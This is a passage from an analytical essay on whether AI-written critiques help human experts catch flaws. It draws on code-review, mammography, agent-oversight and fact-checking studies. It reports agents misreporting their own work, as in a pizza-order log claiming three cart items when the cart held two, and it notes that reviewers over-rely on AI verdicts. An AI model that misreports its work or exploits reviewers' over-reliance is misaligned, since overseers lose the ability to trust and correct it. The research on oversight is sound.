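One indirect test of whether critics find decisive flaws is whether they find more wrong with work that was rejected. In PRISM, human reviewers raised significantly more critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, but none of the five AI systems did. That comparison is unfair to the AI systems, since the human reviews helped to decide which papers were rejected. Nguyen and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5.5, which made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. The pattern held for comments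 that it rated as major. However, they compared extremes, such as highly cited papers with rejected ones that never appeared anywhere, and most reviewers have to judge papers that are closer in quality.

Conferences have started to use AI critiques on a large scale, but they have mostly published what authors think of them. The 2026 conference of the AAAI, an association for AI research, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track. Wu reports that most authors who took part found the reviews useful and preferred them to human ones, but authors can like a review that missed the worst problem in their paper. In a more informative survey, from a pilot at other conferences, 35.4% of theory-paper authors said the AI had found gaps that took them over an hour to fix.

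#### What the figures imply for a reviewer

If recall on known flaws is used as an estimate of r, the critic's recall on decisive flaws, the simple model gives rough odds that the reviewer will catch the decisive flaw. At the 72% recall that Opus 5 reached on open-source code, she would catch it 64% of the time. If the full 25.5-point drop applied to Opus 5 on private code, r would be about 46%, and she would catch the flaw 45% of the time. At the 39% recall from PeerReview Bench, she would catch it 39% of the time, hardly better than the 37.5% assumed for a neutral summary.

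For long agent runs, r is unknown. The closest figure comes from Smyth and colleagues, whose agents missed 32% of the planted errors even when they touched every file. That would put r at 68% for a critic that reads the whole run, and lower for one that doesn't.

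## How a list of flaws changes what experts check

In the simple model of the two aids, a reviewer with a critique finds an unlisted flaw only a third as often as she would without the list. The closest test of that assumption comes from a code-review experiment with an AI critic from the GPT-4 era.

### Three versions of a code review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. Twenty-eight were working professionals and one was a graduate student who used to be one. Their median programming experience was ten years. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 errors in them, an average of four per version. Most were problems with structure or documentation, such as duplicated code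 or a comment that contradicted the code next to it. About 22% of the errors in Java and 36% of those in Python affected how the program worked.

The analysis covers 72 code reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers started with no comments. In the second, the code editor already contained comments by ChatGPT, which the researchers had simply asked for a detailed code review. In the third, the editor contained a comment on every planted error and no others. The researchers had written this complete list themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was machine-made. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own.

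| | No aid | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the aid (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted errors in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
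| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues than unaided developers but found no more of the planted errors. Most of the extra issues were minor. Two developers from outside the experiment graded the issues from 1 (fixing it is optional) to 3 (the code can't be approved like this), so a 3 comes close to a decisive flaw. The planted errors averaged 2.2, other issues raised by unaided developers averaged 1.8, and other issues raised by ChatGPT averaged 1.6. In one comment that both graders rated low, ChatGPT praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to explain it. It missed an error in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The graders' agreement was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.315), but one gave a 1 and the other a 3 in just 5% of cases.

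The complete list raised detection of the planted errors, usually to 100%. In the other two conditions, developers found every planted error in only 12 of 48 reviews. So developers readily accepted true items on a list, at least when the programs were short enough to check each item quickly. The weakness of ChatGPT's reviews was that they listed only 42% of the planted errors on average.

Neither aid saved time. The reviews with an aid took about 15 minutes longer on average, but the medians (37, 42 and 50 minutes) are closer together, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Even a perfect list takes time to check, because the developers had no way of knowing that it was perfect. They were also hardly more confident with it than without any aid, though they found twice as many planted errors. Tufano and colleagues suggest that a list of problems doesn't help a reviewer understand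 the program, and that adding a summary of the code might. No group got such a summary, so the experiment can't show whether it would have helped more than the list. (All developers could look up a description of the program they were reviewing.)

### Did the list displace the developers' own search?

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted errors, and the final reviews contained 50%. If the developers kept every planted error on the list, they can't have found many of the others:

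(0.50 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.08 / 0.58 ≈ 14%

Unaided developers found 50% of all planted errors. On this estimate, developers with ChatGPT's list found unlisted errors at less than a third of that rate, which is close to the simple model's assumption.

The estimate is rather rough, however, because the 42% is a mean and the 50% a median, and with only one to seven errors in each program, a median can easily shift by ten points or more. The 14% is also a minimum, since the developers may have deleted some correct comments. Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average. (The means in the table give 81%, so the 89% is presumably an average of each review's share.) If developers kept only 89% of the listed planted errors, they must have found about 22% of the unlisted ones. But developers with the complete list kept practically all of the planted errors,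 so the true figure is probably closer to 14%.

A bigger problem is the comparison with 50%, the share of all errors that unaided developers found. ChatGPT presumably listed the easier errors, and the ones it missed would have been harder for unaided developers too. If unaided developers found 70% of the errors that ChatGPT listed, they must have found about 36% of the others to reach 50% overall. If they found every error that ChatGPT listed, they found only 14% of the others, the same share as developers with the list, and the list didn't make developers miss other errors. They're unlikely to have found every one, but the right figure to compare with 14% is probably well below 50%. Tufano and colleagues don't report how unaided developers did on the errors that ChatGPT missed, but their data are public, so somebody could work it out.

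The sample is also small. In the study's statistical model, the odds of finding a planted error are almost exactly the same with or without ChatGPT's review, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about half the odds to about double. A developer who finds 50% of the errors unaided could find anywhere from 33% to 66% with the review, so the experiment can't rule out that ChatGPT's reviews helped or harmed considerably.

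The other figures suggest that developers kept looking for problems after reading a list. Those with the complete list added about 5.6 issues of their own. Unaided developers reported 7.7, but about two of these were planted errors that the complete list already covered, which leaves about 5.7 for comparison. Developers with ChatGPT's review added only 4.7, though the review probably already included some issues they would have found themselves.

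The list seems to have had more effect on where they looked. Each review covered about as many lines of code in all three conditions, but the 24 unaided reviews together covered 484 different lines and the 24 with ChatGPT's comments only 371. Developers who started from the same list mostly commented on the same places. In three unaided reviews of the number converter, for example, developers raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had commented on. With ChatGPT's review, three developers raised only three such issues. (These are the lines they commented on. They may have read others and found nothing wrong.)

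If the statistician's critique missed step 143, she and a second statistician using the same critique might both miss it. Two unaided reviewers would be more likely to look in different places.

Reviewers' attention to code also depends on the order in which they read it. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another experiment they cite, Spadini and colleagues gave some of their 85 participants existing review comments. The comments helped them find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked, so a list of flaws may sometimes make a reviewer more alert to similar flaws elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues nevertheless recommend using an automated review only as a further check after a manual one.

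### Four reviewers with the same critique

Reviewers who read the same critique may also reach more similar verdicts. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took one paper that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of it that listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score. Four researchers then scored the paper based on this critique, though they could also open the paper itself.

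| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 |
| New reviewers with the AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 |

On the conference's scale, 3 means reject, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 means accept. The original reviewers disagreed about whether the paper was good, but nearly all the new ones gave it a 5.

Wang and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain this, with the shared critique pulling everyone's judgement towards the same point. But the comparison covered a single paper, and different people gave the two sets of scores, so the narrower spread could be due to chance. The original reviewers had also seen the authors' reply to their criticisms before settling on their scores. Two of the four new reviewers never opened the paper, so they had little besides the critique to disagree about.

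The same list of strengths and weaknesses can also support quite different verdicts, depending on how much weight a reader gives each item. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8.

All four reviewers found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their output. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought it made their output worse and worried that the critique might be biased or inadequately validated.

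If critiques do have this effect, agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose the city hires three statisticians instead of one, and all three approve the report. Their agreement would be fairly reassuring if they had worked independently, but if they all started from the same critique and it didn't mention step 143, they might all have approved the report because the critic left that step out.

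### Marks on mammograms

Radiologists began using software that points out possible problems long before code reviewers did. In breast cancer screening, computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) so that the radiologist looks at them again. Each mark is like a critique item that gives a location but no explanation. The US regulator approved the first such software in 1998, and by 2008 American radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

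*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) shows how such marks affected individual readers. It used 120 mammograms that radiologists had originally judged normal. In 31 of these cases, the woman developed cancer before her next screening (an interval cancer). Nineteen radiologists read the mammograms with and without the software's marks.

| | Without marks | With marks |
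|---|---|---|
| Readings of cancer cases in which the radiologist found the cancer | 190 of 589 (32%) | 248 of 589 (42%) |
| Readings of cancer-free cases in which the radiologist called the woman back | 287 of 1,691 (17%) | 405 of 1,691 (24%) |

The marks helped radiologists find cancers, but they also led to more false alarms. The software placed 340 marks, an average of 2.8 per case, and marked 82% of the cancer-free cases at least once. Only about 18 of the 340 marks (roughly 5%) pointed to a visible sign of cancer.

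The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cancer cases, so the 19 radiologists had a correct mark available in 304 readings. They found the cancer in only 248 readings across all 31 cases, so they must have passed over at least 56 correct marks, or 18%. They probably passed over more, since some of the cancers they found were presumably unmarked. A reader who has dismissed so many false marks can easily dismiss a correct one.

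False alarms also matter more when the real problem is rare. A quarter of these cases had cancer, but in ordinary screening fewer than one woman in a hundred does. If the same changes applied to 1,000 women, seven of whom had cancer, radiologists using the marks would find 0.7 more cancers and call back about 70 more healthy women. The true ratio would differ, because the cancers in this test were ones that radiologists had already missed once. Similarly, if a city's reports rarely contained a decisive flaw, critiques would mostly add false alarms.

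In everyday practice, even the gain in detection was hard to find. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* describes a study of 323,973 women who had mammograms between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared nearly the same share of healthy women, 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. According to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to describe the same study, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities took part.

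This study used existing records, so the women and radiologists in the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* summarises two earlier studies that were also discouraging. Fenton and colleagues found that the software made radiologists less accurate overall, and a 2011 study found that it led them to call back more women without finding more cancers.

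The evidence is mixed. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a systematic review in which a single radiologist usually found more cancers with detection software than without it, and about as many as two radiologists did. The software also led to more call-backs. A smaller test with 20 readers and 100 cases, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, found slight gains in detection, none statistically significant.

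It isn't clear why a tool that marks many cancers did so little in practice. Radiologists may have searched less carefully outside the marks, as the developers perhaps did. They may have stopped taking the marks seriously. Or the marks may have added nothing, as in a study where the software didn't detect any cancer that the radiologist hadn't already noticed. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and we can't tell from overall detection rates which one is right.

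### The MASAI trial

Newer software has done much better. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

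Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
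| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found more cancers with 44% less reading, and they didn't call back a larger share of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

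Interval cancers, which surface between screenings, are a useful check for displacement. If the software had drawn radiologists' attention away from cancers it didn't flag, there should have been more interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues found 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't prove a decrease.

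#### What differs from the older software

The biggest difference is probably the number of false alarms. If every mammogram in the control group was read twice, a 44% reduction leaves an average of 1.12 readings in the AI group, so about 12% of examinations there must have scored 10 and gone to a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same version of the software as MASAI, but on other mammograms. The software gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45.0% of interval cancers.

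The software from 2003 marked the right spot in 52% of interval cancer cases, which is no worse than the new software. But it also marked 82% of the cancer-free cases, while the new software seems to give its highest score to only about an eighth of all examinations. The comparison is rough, since the mammograms were different and a score for a whole examination isn't the same as a mark on one spot. Still, it suggests that the main improvement on hard cases is fewer false alarms. For critics of long AI work, this would mean that precision can matter to a reviewer even if recall on the most difficult flaws stays the same.

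The newer software also triages cases by selecting which ones get more attention, whereas the older software only added marks. In MASAI, a second radiologist read the examinations that the software rated most suspicious, and a second reader can help even if nobody looks at the marks. A company could use a critic the same way, by assigning a second reviewer to the reports with the most serious alleged flaws.

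The third difference is when the marks enter the process. MASAI combined marks and triage in one group, so it can't show how much either contributed. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists didn't see the AI's results while they were reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software as an independent third reader after two radiologists. If its score exceeded a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This also worked better than conventional reading, without the risk that a list would distract the radiologists as they read. But neither trial randomly assigned women between the two AI procedures, so the trials don't show which is better.

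MASAI is strong evidence that experts can benefit from software that points out suspicious findings, but its task is much narrower than reviewing long AI work. Radiologists look for one kind of problem in a few images and can see the marked spot immediately. The statistician has to consider many kinds of flaw, and checking a single one can mean going back to the city's records. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates flagging findings in images from open-ended diagnosis for a similar reason. The control groups in these trials also had no neutral summary, so the trials don't show that marks work better than a description.

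### Comments that developers didn't act on

An expert can also ignore most of a list. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied AI tools that automatically comment on proposed code changes (pull requests) on GitHub. They collected more than 22,000 comments from projects that used these tools. Their main analysis compared 4,486 English comments from four AI tools with 1,166 comments by people on the same projects. An AI model judged whether later code changes had addressed each comment, and its judgements matched human ones in about 91% of the cases where the file had changed.

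Developers acted on 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. (The paper's discussion calls these shares of valid comments, but its table counts all comments.) The shares are about 79% for human comments and 9% for AI comments if we exclude mere praise, comments too vague to act on, and a few unclear cases.

This looks very different from the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, where developers kept most of what ChatGPT had written. But keeping a comment that's already in a review takes no effort, whereas acting on one means changing the code. Tufano and colleagues also studied reviewers, while Sun and colleagues studied whether anyone changed the code, which is usually up to its author. Code authors may be less willing than reviewers to accept criticism. Of 50 replies to AI comments that hadn't led to a change, 64% defended the code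 as it was.

The rate may be low because many of the comments were wrong or trivial. "Valid" here means only that a comment was specific enough to act on. The tools ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, and newer critics are much more accurate. Developers acted on 12.6% of the valid comments by GPT-4 models and 5.4% of those by GPT-3.5 models, although the tools also differed in other ways.

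The number of comments may have affected how often developers acted on them. The most popular tool left about nine per pull request and covered all the changes to a file in one comment, so developers had to work out which lines it meant. Developers acted on 6.5% to 19.2% of comments from tools that commented on specific lines, compared with 0.9% to 4.2% for tools that commented on whole files. When developers had to request a review from the most popular tool, they acted on 12.8% of its valid comments, compared with 6.8% when it ran automatically. These are only correlations, and people who request a review may be more willing to use it.

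The most experienced contributors acted on the smallest share of valid AI comments. Among people with at most 124 earlier changes to a project, 16% of these comments led to a change, compared with only 3.3% among those with more than about 1,000. Experienced contributors may make fewer mistakes, or have information about the project that the tool lacks. They may also have stopped reading the comments, in which case they would miss the occasional one that points to a serious bug.

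## Experiments that vary the format of AI help

A search in October 2026 of one preprint archive, limited to papers posted since June 2025, found no experiment that gave one group of experts a neutral summary and another group a critique of the same long work. Such a trial may exist elsewhere. One paper from the search, *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), describes a planned pilot with 50 students from one laboratory. Each student will first write a review alone and lock it. Some will then get AI feedback while the others continue without help for the same length of time, and none will get a neutral summary. The equal time is a good precaution, because students with a critique might otherwise find more flaws simply by working longer.

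Some experiments compare several formats of AI help, but none of these formats is purely a neutral summary or purely a critique. They mix three features that also occur together in item 4 of the invented critique, which selects evidence (step 143), names a suspected flaw (the unreported deletion), and comes close to a verdict on the whole report ("could change the main result"). A neutral summary also selects evidence, but it names no flaw and adds no verdict to the agent's own conclusion. So if critiques beat summaries in a direct trial, the reason could be the allegation, the hint at a verdict, or just a better choice of evidence.

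### Three Microsoft studies of agent runs

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience with agents.

Magentic-UI's ordinary display lists every step, summarises each group of steps and ends with a summary of the run, so it is mostly neutral description. In the first study, participants used this display to supervise a few everyday tasks. They could step in at any time, yet 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and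 estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, according to which the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

The second study tested three shorter formats. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, saw a question and the agent's finished answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The first format was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a cited summary, a short text that justified the answer and outlined the process, with links to screenshots. The third was a two-part checklist of the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium question, one assumption might be that the family doesn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different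 price. The full trace was available with every format.

| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

(The paper gives only percentages, but no other counts fit them. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct response.)

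The cited summary resembles a neutral summary, and the checklist is the closest format to a critique, so comparing the last two rows looks like a rough version of the missing trial. The comparison can't replace that trial, because the checklist's advantage on wrong answers is only three judgements. Each format was also tested on its own three tasks, only two of which had a wrong answer. If one of the flowchart's two wrong-answer tasks was unusually hard, that could explain its poor result.

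Participants' written explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." The flowchart showed little except the process, and a sensible plan, like the words "cleaned the merged data", can describe a run with a mistake as well as one without. But participants also used the process to find errors, for instance by noticing that the agent had never checked one of the criteria in the question. They went back to the full trace most often with the checklist, which showed the least of the process.

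#### Close to a critique

The checklist resembles a critique because it singles out decisions that could change the answer and reports unmet requirements, which are alleged flaws. One participant liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas the other two formats conveyed only confidence in the result. But the checklist lists assumptions without saying whether they are wrong. The statistician's might read "The agent treated blank earnings as missing data," which would direct her to the right decision but leave her to realise that it was a mistake.

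The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand, based on the agent's own account of the run. If the agent reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist marked it as met, even if it wasn't. Reviewers could therefore use the checklist to spot a questionable choice but not a false report, which is a common problem when agents describe their own work. A critic model is supposed to check such claims against the record.

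Writing the assumptions by hand can also help, because a person who has studied a run can pick the few that matter, while an AI model might miss them or bury them among trivial ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that an automatic version would make its own mistakes and need separate testing.

#### The controlled study

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into Magentic-UI's display. They linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passage of the trace, which they highlighted, and added a short summary with citations. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of each set was wrong. This time the same tasks appeared with both displays. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

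Participants judged 35 of the 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary display and 37 (77%) with the new checklist display. According to the averages in the paper, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from two right answers that participants rejected with the ordinary display and nobody rejected with the checklist.

Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary one. The confidence interval for this difference includes zero, so the abstract's claim that the design reduced the time spent finding errors is tentative.

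The effect on confidence is more worrying. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

| Judgement | Ordinary display | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the ordinary display, participants were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the checklist, they were about equally sure of both. The increase from 3.6 to 4.8 is based on 11 judgements per display, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero, but it fits what participants said. One said they accepted the answer because the steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks next to completed requirements contributed, since some of the ticks were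 wrong.

Participants often checked the parts that were easiest to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Most didn't use the short cited summary. When a list contained few or no assumptions, two participants suspected it was incomplete.

### Ten kinds of help with fact-checking

The Microsoft studies changed several things at once, so they can't show which part of a format helped or harmed. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the parts more systematically in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate, and built an AI assistant to help. The assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out relevant quotes, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict on the sentence. A program checks that the quotes are verbatim. Because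 the output always has the same structure, the researchers could show or hide each part.

They also measured the assistant's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence. If 30 of 40 usable runs reached the same verdict, its confidence was 75%. The main comparison used the 280 hardest of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, and it was right 60.5% of the time. Each of the ten conditions had about 72 raters, recruited through the online study site Prolific.

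| What raters saw | Accuracy on all hard sentences | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | – | – |

(The 45% isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row. The paper also disagrees with itself about unaided raters. A caption gives 69.3%, while the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the breakdown by right and wrong verdicts. Quotes therefore raised accuracy by about four points or six, depending on the figure.)

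Search results with quotes were the only form of help that made raters significantly more accurate overall. They helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, probably because a quote can be useful even if the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, they did even better on the sentences it got right, but much worse than people without help on the sentences it got wrong. This over-reliance occurred even though the display warned raters that the information could be misleading, and a bonus for accurate ratings didn't reduce it.

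The case for quotes is weaker than it looks in the table. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, so one moderately significant result (p = 0.023) could be due to chance. Quotes alone also weren't significantly better overall than quotes with reasoning and verdicts. The evidence of over-reliance is stronger because the drop on sentences the assistant got wrong was highly significant.

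Every kind of help also made raters slower, much as developers took longer with a list of issues in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Raters took longest with search results alone, perhaps because they had to find the relevant passages themselves.

#### When a verdict is worth showing

The figures allow a rough estimate of when raters should see a verdict. Let a be the share of sentences that the assistant gets right. If the rates in the table applied to any mix of sentences, raters' accuracy would be:

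With quotes: 0.793a + 0.64(1 − a)

With quotes, reasoning and verdicts: 0.86a + 0.45(1 − a)

Raters would be more accurate with the full output than with just the quotes only when a is above about 74%. But once a exceeds about 76%, the assistant on its own is more accurate than raters who see its full output. The full output would therefore produce the most accurate ratings only when a is between about 74% and 76%.

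The real thresholds will differ, because people are also more accurate on easier sentences. The calculation measures only average accuracy, and a company might want human reviewers mainly to catch the AI's rare but serious errors. That would be another reason to hide the verdict, because those errors are harder to catch when reviewers see the full output.

#### Practised raters

In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice and now judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly without help. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that help has to change as people get better at a task.

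The paper's best overall accuracy, 91.3% on all 1,918 sentences, came from letting the assistant decide the easier sentences alone and a majority of raters with quotes decide the rest. The assistant alone reached 87.7%, and the same arrangement with unaided raters reached 89.3%. But the raters with quotes worked in a later round that was open to everyone from the earlier ones, so practice may also explain some of the two-point gain over unaided raters.

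The benefit probably faded because the raters got better at searching the web, which is the part of the work that the quotes saved them. Experts start with more skill than any of these raters, which suggests that the help might benefit them less. But experience with statistics doesn't tell the statistician what an agent did at step 143. Unless she reads the whole trace, something has to select that step for her.

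#### What a single sentence leaves out

Each task consisted of one sentence, so the raters never had to find the claim that needed checking. In the simple model of the two aids, this experiment therefore provides some evidence about c, the chance that a reviewer confirms a listed flaw, but none about r, the chance that the critique lists it. It also doesn't distinguish minor flaws from decisive ones, because the right verdict on any false sentence was "inaccurate".

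Quotes are also more conclusive in fact-checking than in reviewing an agent run. If a reliable website gives the vitamin C content of strawberries, a rater only has to compare the sentence with that figure. For the statistician, the corresponding quote would be the line of code that deletes the blank rows. It proves that the agent deleted them, but to see that this was wrong, she also needs to know what a blank means in the city's records. An aid that selects evidence for long work may therefore have to bring together passages from several places.

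### Checking an answer one already believes

Reviewers usually know the AI's conclusion before they start checking its work. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people did well when they saw evidence without the assistant's conclusion, but the statistician has to review the conclusion, so she can't avoid seeing it. The *FindTheFlaws* group studied this situation in two experiments.

In the larger experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right; its actual accuracy was 75%. About half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4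 that were meant to help them check its answer. These suggested where to look without naming a flaw, like advising the statistician to "find out how the agent handled missing data."

After up to 16 hours of research, participants with the six questions had 73% of their answers correct, and those without them had 74%. The difference isn't significant. Anyone who had accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

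The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong. Participants often commented that they had found nothing to contradict the model. This was weak evidence that the answers were right, because the subjects were difficult and participants weren't required to have expertise in them. Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

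GPT-4's suggestions in this experiment weren't very good. For the 12 questions it had answered wrongly, subject experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would probably lead a layperson towards the right answer. Among those it had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. A reviewer who works through such a list spends most of the time on unhelpful leads, and may then feel that the answer has been thoroughly checked. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether a critique that points to a specific error would help.

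#### Arguments for both answers

An earlier experiment came closer to testing critiques. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each discussed four questions with a GPT-3.5 model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. If the model's answer is A, an argument for B is in effect a critique of that answer.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which wasn't a significant improvement, and the model alone again scored 75%. But people who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were significantly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, as one would want from a critique. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, however, and each participant had only one question that the model got wrong. People who had read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities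 overall, so they may have become more sceptical without judging the answers any better.

In 72 cases, a participant got the answer right although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that the model had switched to the right answer by itself in 20 of them. In 40 others, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. A reviewer reading an agent's final report can't do either unless they can also question the agent.

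Separating right from wrong AI answers also changes how earlier successes look. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a wrong answer were longer, with 5.6 human messages on average compared with 4.5. People may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on everything else. This would raise their score without any ability to spot the model's errors. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the correlation doesn't prove it.)

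### Two candidate answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked whether Jain and colleagues' findings extend beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including questions about long texts, graduate-level science and AI agents that might be deceiving their users. More than 420 laypeople answered them without help. On the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about, other participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

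On the 122 questions used to evaluate this help, people answered 28.4% correctly without it and 38.3% with it, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. The 5.3-point rise on questions it had answered incorrectly was not statistically significant. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

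This looks like the opposite of the result from Recchia and colleagues' experiment, where reading arguments for both answers helped mainly when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues showed raters two full outputs for opposite verdicts, which didn't help whether the AI was right or wrong. The three formats present two sides in different ways. Xu and colleagues' participants saw two suggestions in a fixed order, and the right answer wasn't always among them. Recchia and colleagues' participants chose between only two possible answers and could question the model after reading both arguments. Jain and colleagues' raters had twice as much text as in any other condition and may have skipped most of it. So an opposing argument doesn't reliably protect people from over-reliance. It probably has to be short, and the reader needs some way to test it.

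#### When the AI chooses the wrong questions

Xu and colleagues also tested a format in which GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered them, and asked people for help with those it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search, but fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from 30 questions or fewer, so only the general pattern is worth noting.

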